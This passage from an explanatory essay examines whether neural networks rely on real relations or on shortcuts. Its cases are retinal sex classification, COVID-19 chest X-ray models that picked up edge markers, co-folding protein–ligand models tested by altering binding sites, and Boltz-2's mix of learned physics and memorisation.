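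The researchers knew each person's sex, so they could measure the network's accuracy, but nobody knew which difference between men's and women's retinal photographs the network had found. It could have been a difference in anatomy or in how clinics photographed men and women.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Parsa Delavari and colleagues searched for these features. They trained their own network to classify sex, studied maps of the regions that most affected its output, and listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's retinas. Nine of the differences appeared in a separate set of photographs, and five of those nine appeared again in a third set. Men's eyes, for example, had longer and more branched blood vessels and a darker area around the optic nerve. After training on such features, ophthalmologists who had performed at chance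 level could classify sex better than chance.

As with the knot theorem, the network only suggested hypotheses, and the researchers tested them without it. The five differences are therefore unlikely to be an artefact of one collection of photographs. But the measurements don't show how much of the network's accuracy comes from those features, because a network could respond to darker tissue near the optic nerve and also to something nobody has found yet.

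### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

The same kind of investigation had a different outcome for networks meant to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Developers in 2020 often took their COVID images from one collection and their healthy images from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee reported that such networks did well on new images from the same collections but much worse on images from other hospitals. Maps of what affected the output highlighted areas outside the lungs, such as the markers that technicians place at the edge of an X-ray to show left and right.

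The fall in accuracy at a new hospital and the maps together are good evidence of a shortcut, because a difference between patients wouldn't explain why a letter at the edge of the image affected the diagnosis. Neither is enough alone, since the patients at the new hospital may be younger or less ill, and such maps can be unreliable.

### Do protein models follow physics?

Co-folding models predict the three-dimensional structure of a protein together with a ligand, a smaller molecule that attaches to it. Drug researchers use them because most drugs work by attaching to a protein. On one standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of their true position, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. A model could reach this accuracy by learning which atoms attract or repel one another, or by learning where ligands usually attach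 in similar proteins.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, distinguished between these possibilities by disrupting the binding site, where the ligand attaches. Their main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, a molecule cells use to store energy. They tested three versions of the protein, each with replacements for the 11 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) whose side chains touch the ATP. The first used glycine, which has almost no side chain, so most of the attraction disappeared. The second used bulky phenylalanine, which should fill the site. The third used amino acids with properties unlike those of the originals.

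With glycine, AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still placed the ATP in roughly the same position. With phenylalanine, two of the four models left it entirely inside the site, and the other two moved it but kept it nearby. Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

Masters and colleagues checked what should happen with simulations based on forces between atoms. These gave the following chances that the ATP would be attached:

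| Binding site of CDK2 | Chance that ATP is attached |
|---|---|
| Original | 61% |
| Replaced with glycine | 42% |
| Filled with phenylalanine | 0% |
| Replaced with dissimilar amino acids | 0% |

In the simulations, ATP is still attached to the glycine version 42% of the time, so that result is weaker evidence against the models than it first appears. The other two versions are a much better test, and the models' predictions for them conflict with the simulations.

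A similar problem affects another of their experiments, in which they added methyl groups to glucose to stop it attaching to a protein. One model, Chai-1, moved the glucose away after a single methyl group, which Masters and colleagues describe as the expected response. But in their simulations, glucose with one methyl group was still attached 81% of the time, and it came off almost completely only with the second. AlphaFold 3, which moved the glucose out gradually, may have been closer to the physics at first.

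The researchers also altered the binding sites of 285 other complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. In the original proteins, AlphaFold 3 placed 78% of the ligands close to their true position when its confidence was high. After the changes, it still placed between 42% and 52% there. Its predictions therefore responded to the changes, but often not enough. It is hard to say how often, because the researchers didn't simulate these 285 complexes, and some of the ligands might really have stayed attached to the altered proteins.

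They attribute the failures to the models' inputs. Besides the protein's own sequence, the models receive a list of related proteins and, in some cases, known structures to use as templates. Changing a few amino acids probably leaves this additional information the same, so a model can place the ligand where it attaches in related proteins. This shortcut is reliable for natural proteins because evolution tends to preserve binding sites. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require altering the list of related proteins as well as the protein's sequence.

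*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* supports the same conclusion, finding that the accuracy of current methods strongly correlates with how similar a complex is to those in the training data. This correlation doesn't rule out that the models have learned some physics, since they may learn it better for the kinds of molecule that appear most often in that data.

### Learned physics and memorisation together

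In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) examined the whole range of structures that one model, Boltz-2, can produce. Proteins move between shapes, and physics determines how much time they spend in each. Boltz-2 starts from random noise and can produce a different structure on each run, so one can compare how often it produces a shape with how often the protein takes that shape. This is slow for rare shapes, because a shape with a 0.0025% chance appears about once in 40,000 runs. Hasyim therefore steered the runs towards rare shapes and corrected the frequencies for the steering.

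In experiments, chignolin, a tiny artificial protein, is unfolded about 45% of the time. Boltz-2 predicted only a 0.0025% chance that it would leave its folded shape. For Src, which can switch between an inactive and an active form, the model produced only structures close to the inactive one. Yet the parts of Src that varied most in those structures were largely those that move when the protein becomes active.

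In another test, Boltz-2 placed a small molecule called 4-FPP in one pocket of the protein p38α with a probability of 99.97%. When Hasyim added a drug that also fits that pocket, the model moved 4-FPP to another pocket, where it attaches in experiments, with a probability of 99.99%. This looks like a response to competition between the molecules, but it could also be partly recall, because the training data included structures of both molecules in their pockets.

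Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 shows both learned physics and memorisation. The two are hard to separate because the training structures are products of physics. Most of these structures also show proteins in crystals, which capture some shapes far more often than others. A model that reproduced how often each shape appears in the database would therefore be wrong about how often it occurs in a cell.

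### What secured or broke the link

In each case, the evidence about the link came from something other than accuracy on ordinary tests.

| Case | Evidence for the link | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Orbits | Probes found forces when the context was short | Forces predicted after fine-tuning didn't follow Newton's law |
| Othello | Editing the represented board changed the moves to match | On small new tasks, answers didn't reliably follow the board |
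| Retina | Five measured differences held up in new photographs | None that broke it, but other cues may contribute |
| Chest X-rays | Doctors already knew that COVID-19 affects the lungs | Accuracy fell at other hospitals, and edge markers affected the output |
| Protein–ligand models | A second drug moved the first to the right pocket | Ligands often stayed after changes that should have removed them |

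Reducing what Sullivan calls link uncertainty requires evidence that the relation exists in the world and evidence that the network relies on it. For Othello, researchers had the first from the rules of the game and obtained the second by editing the board. For chest X-rays, doctors had the first but turned out to lack the second. For the retina, Delavari and colleagues established the relations more firmly than the network's reliance on them. Researchers could test that reliance by editing photographs, for instance by darkening only the area around the optic nerve and checking whether the network becomes more likely to answer "male".
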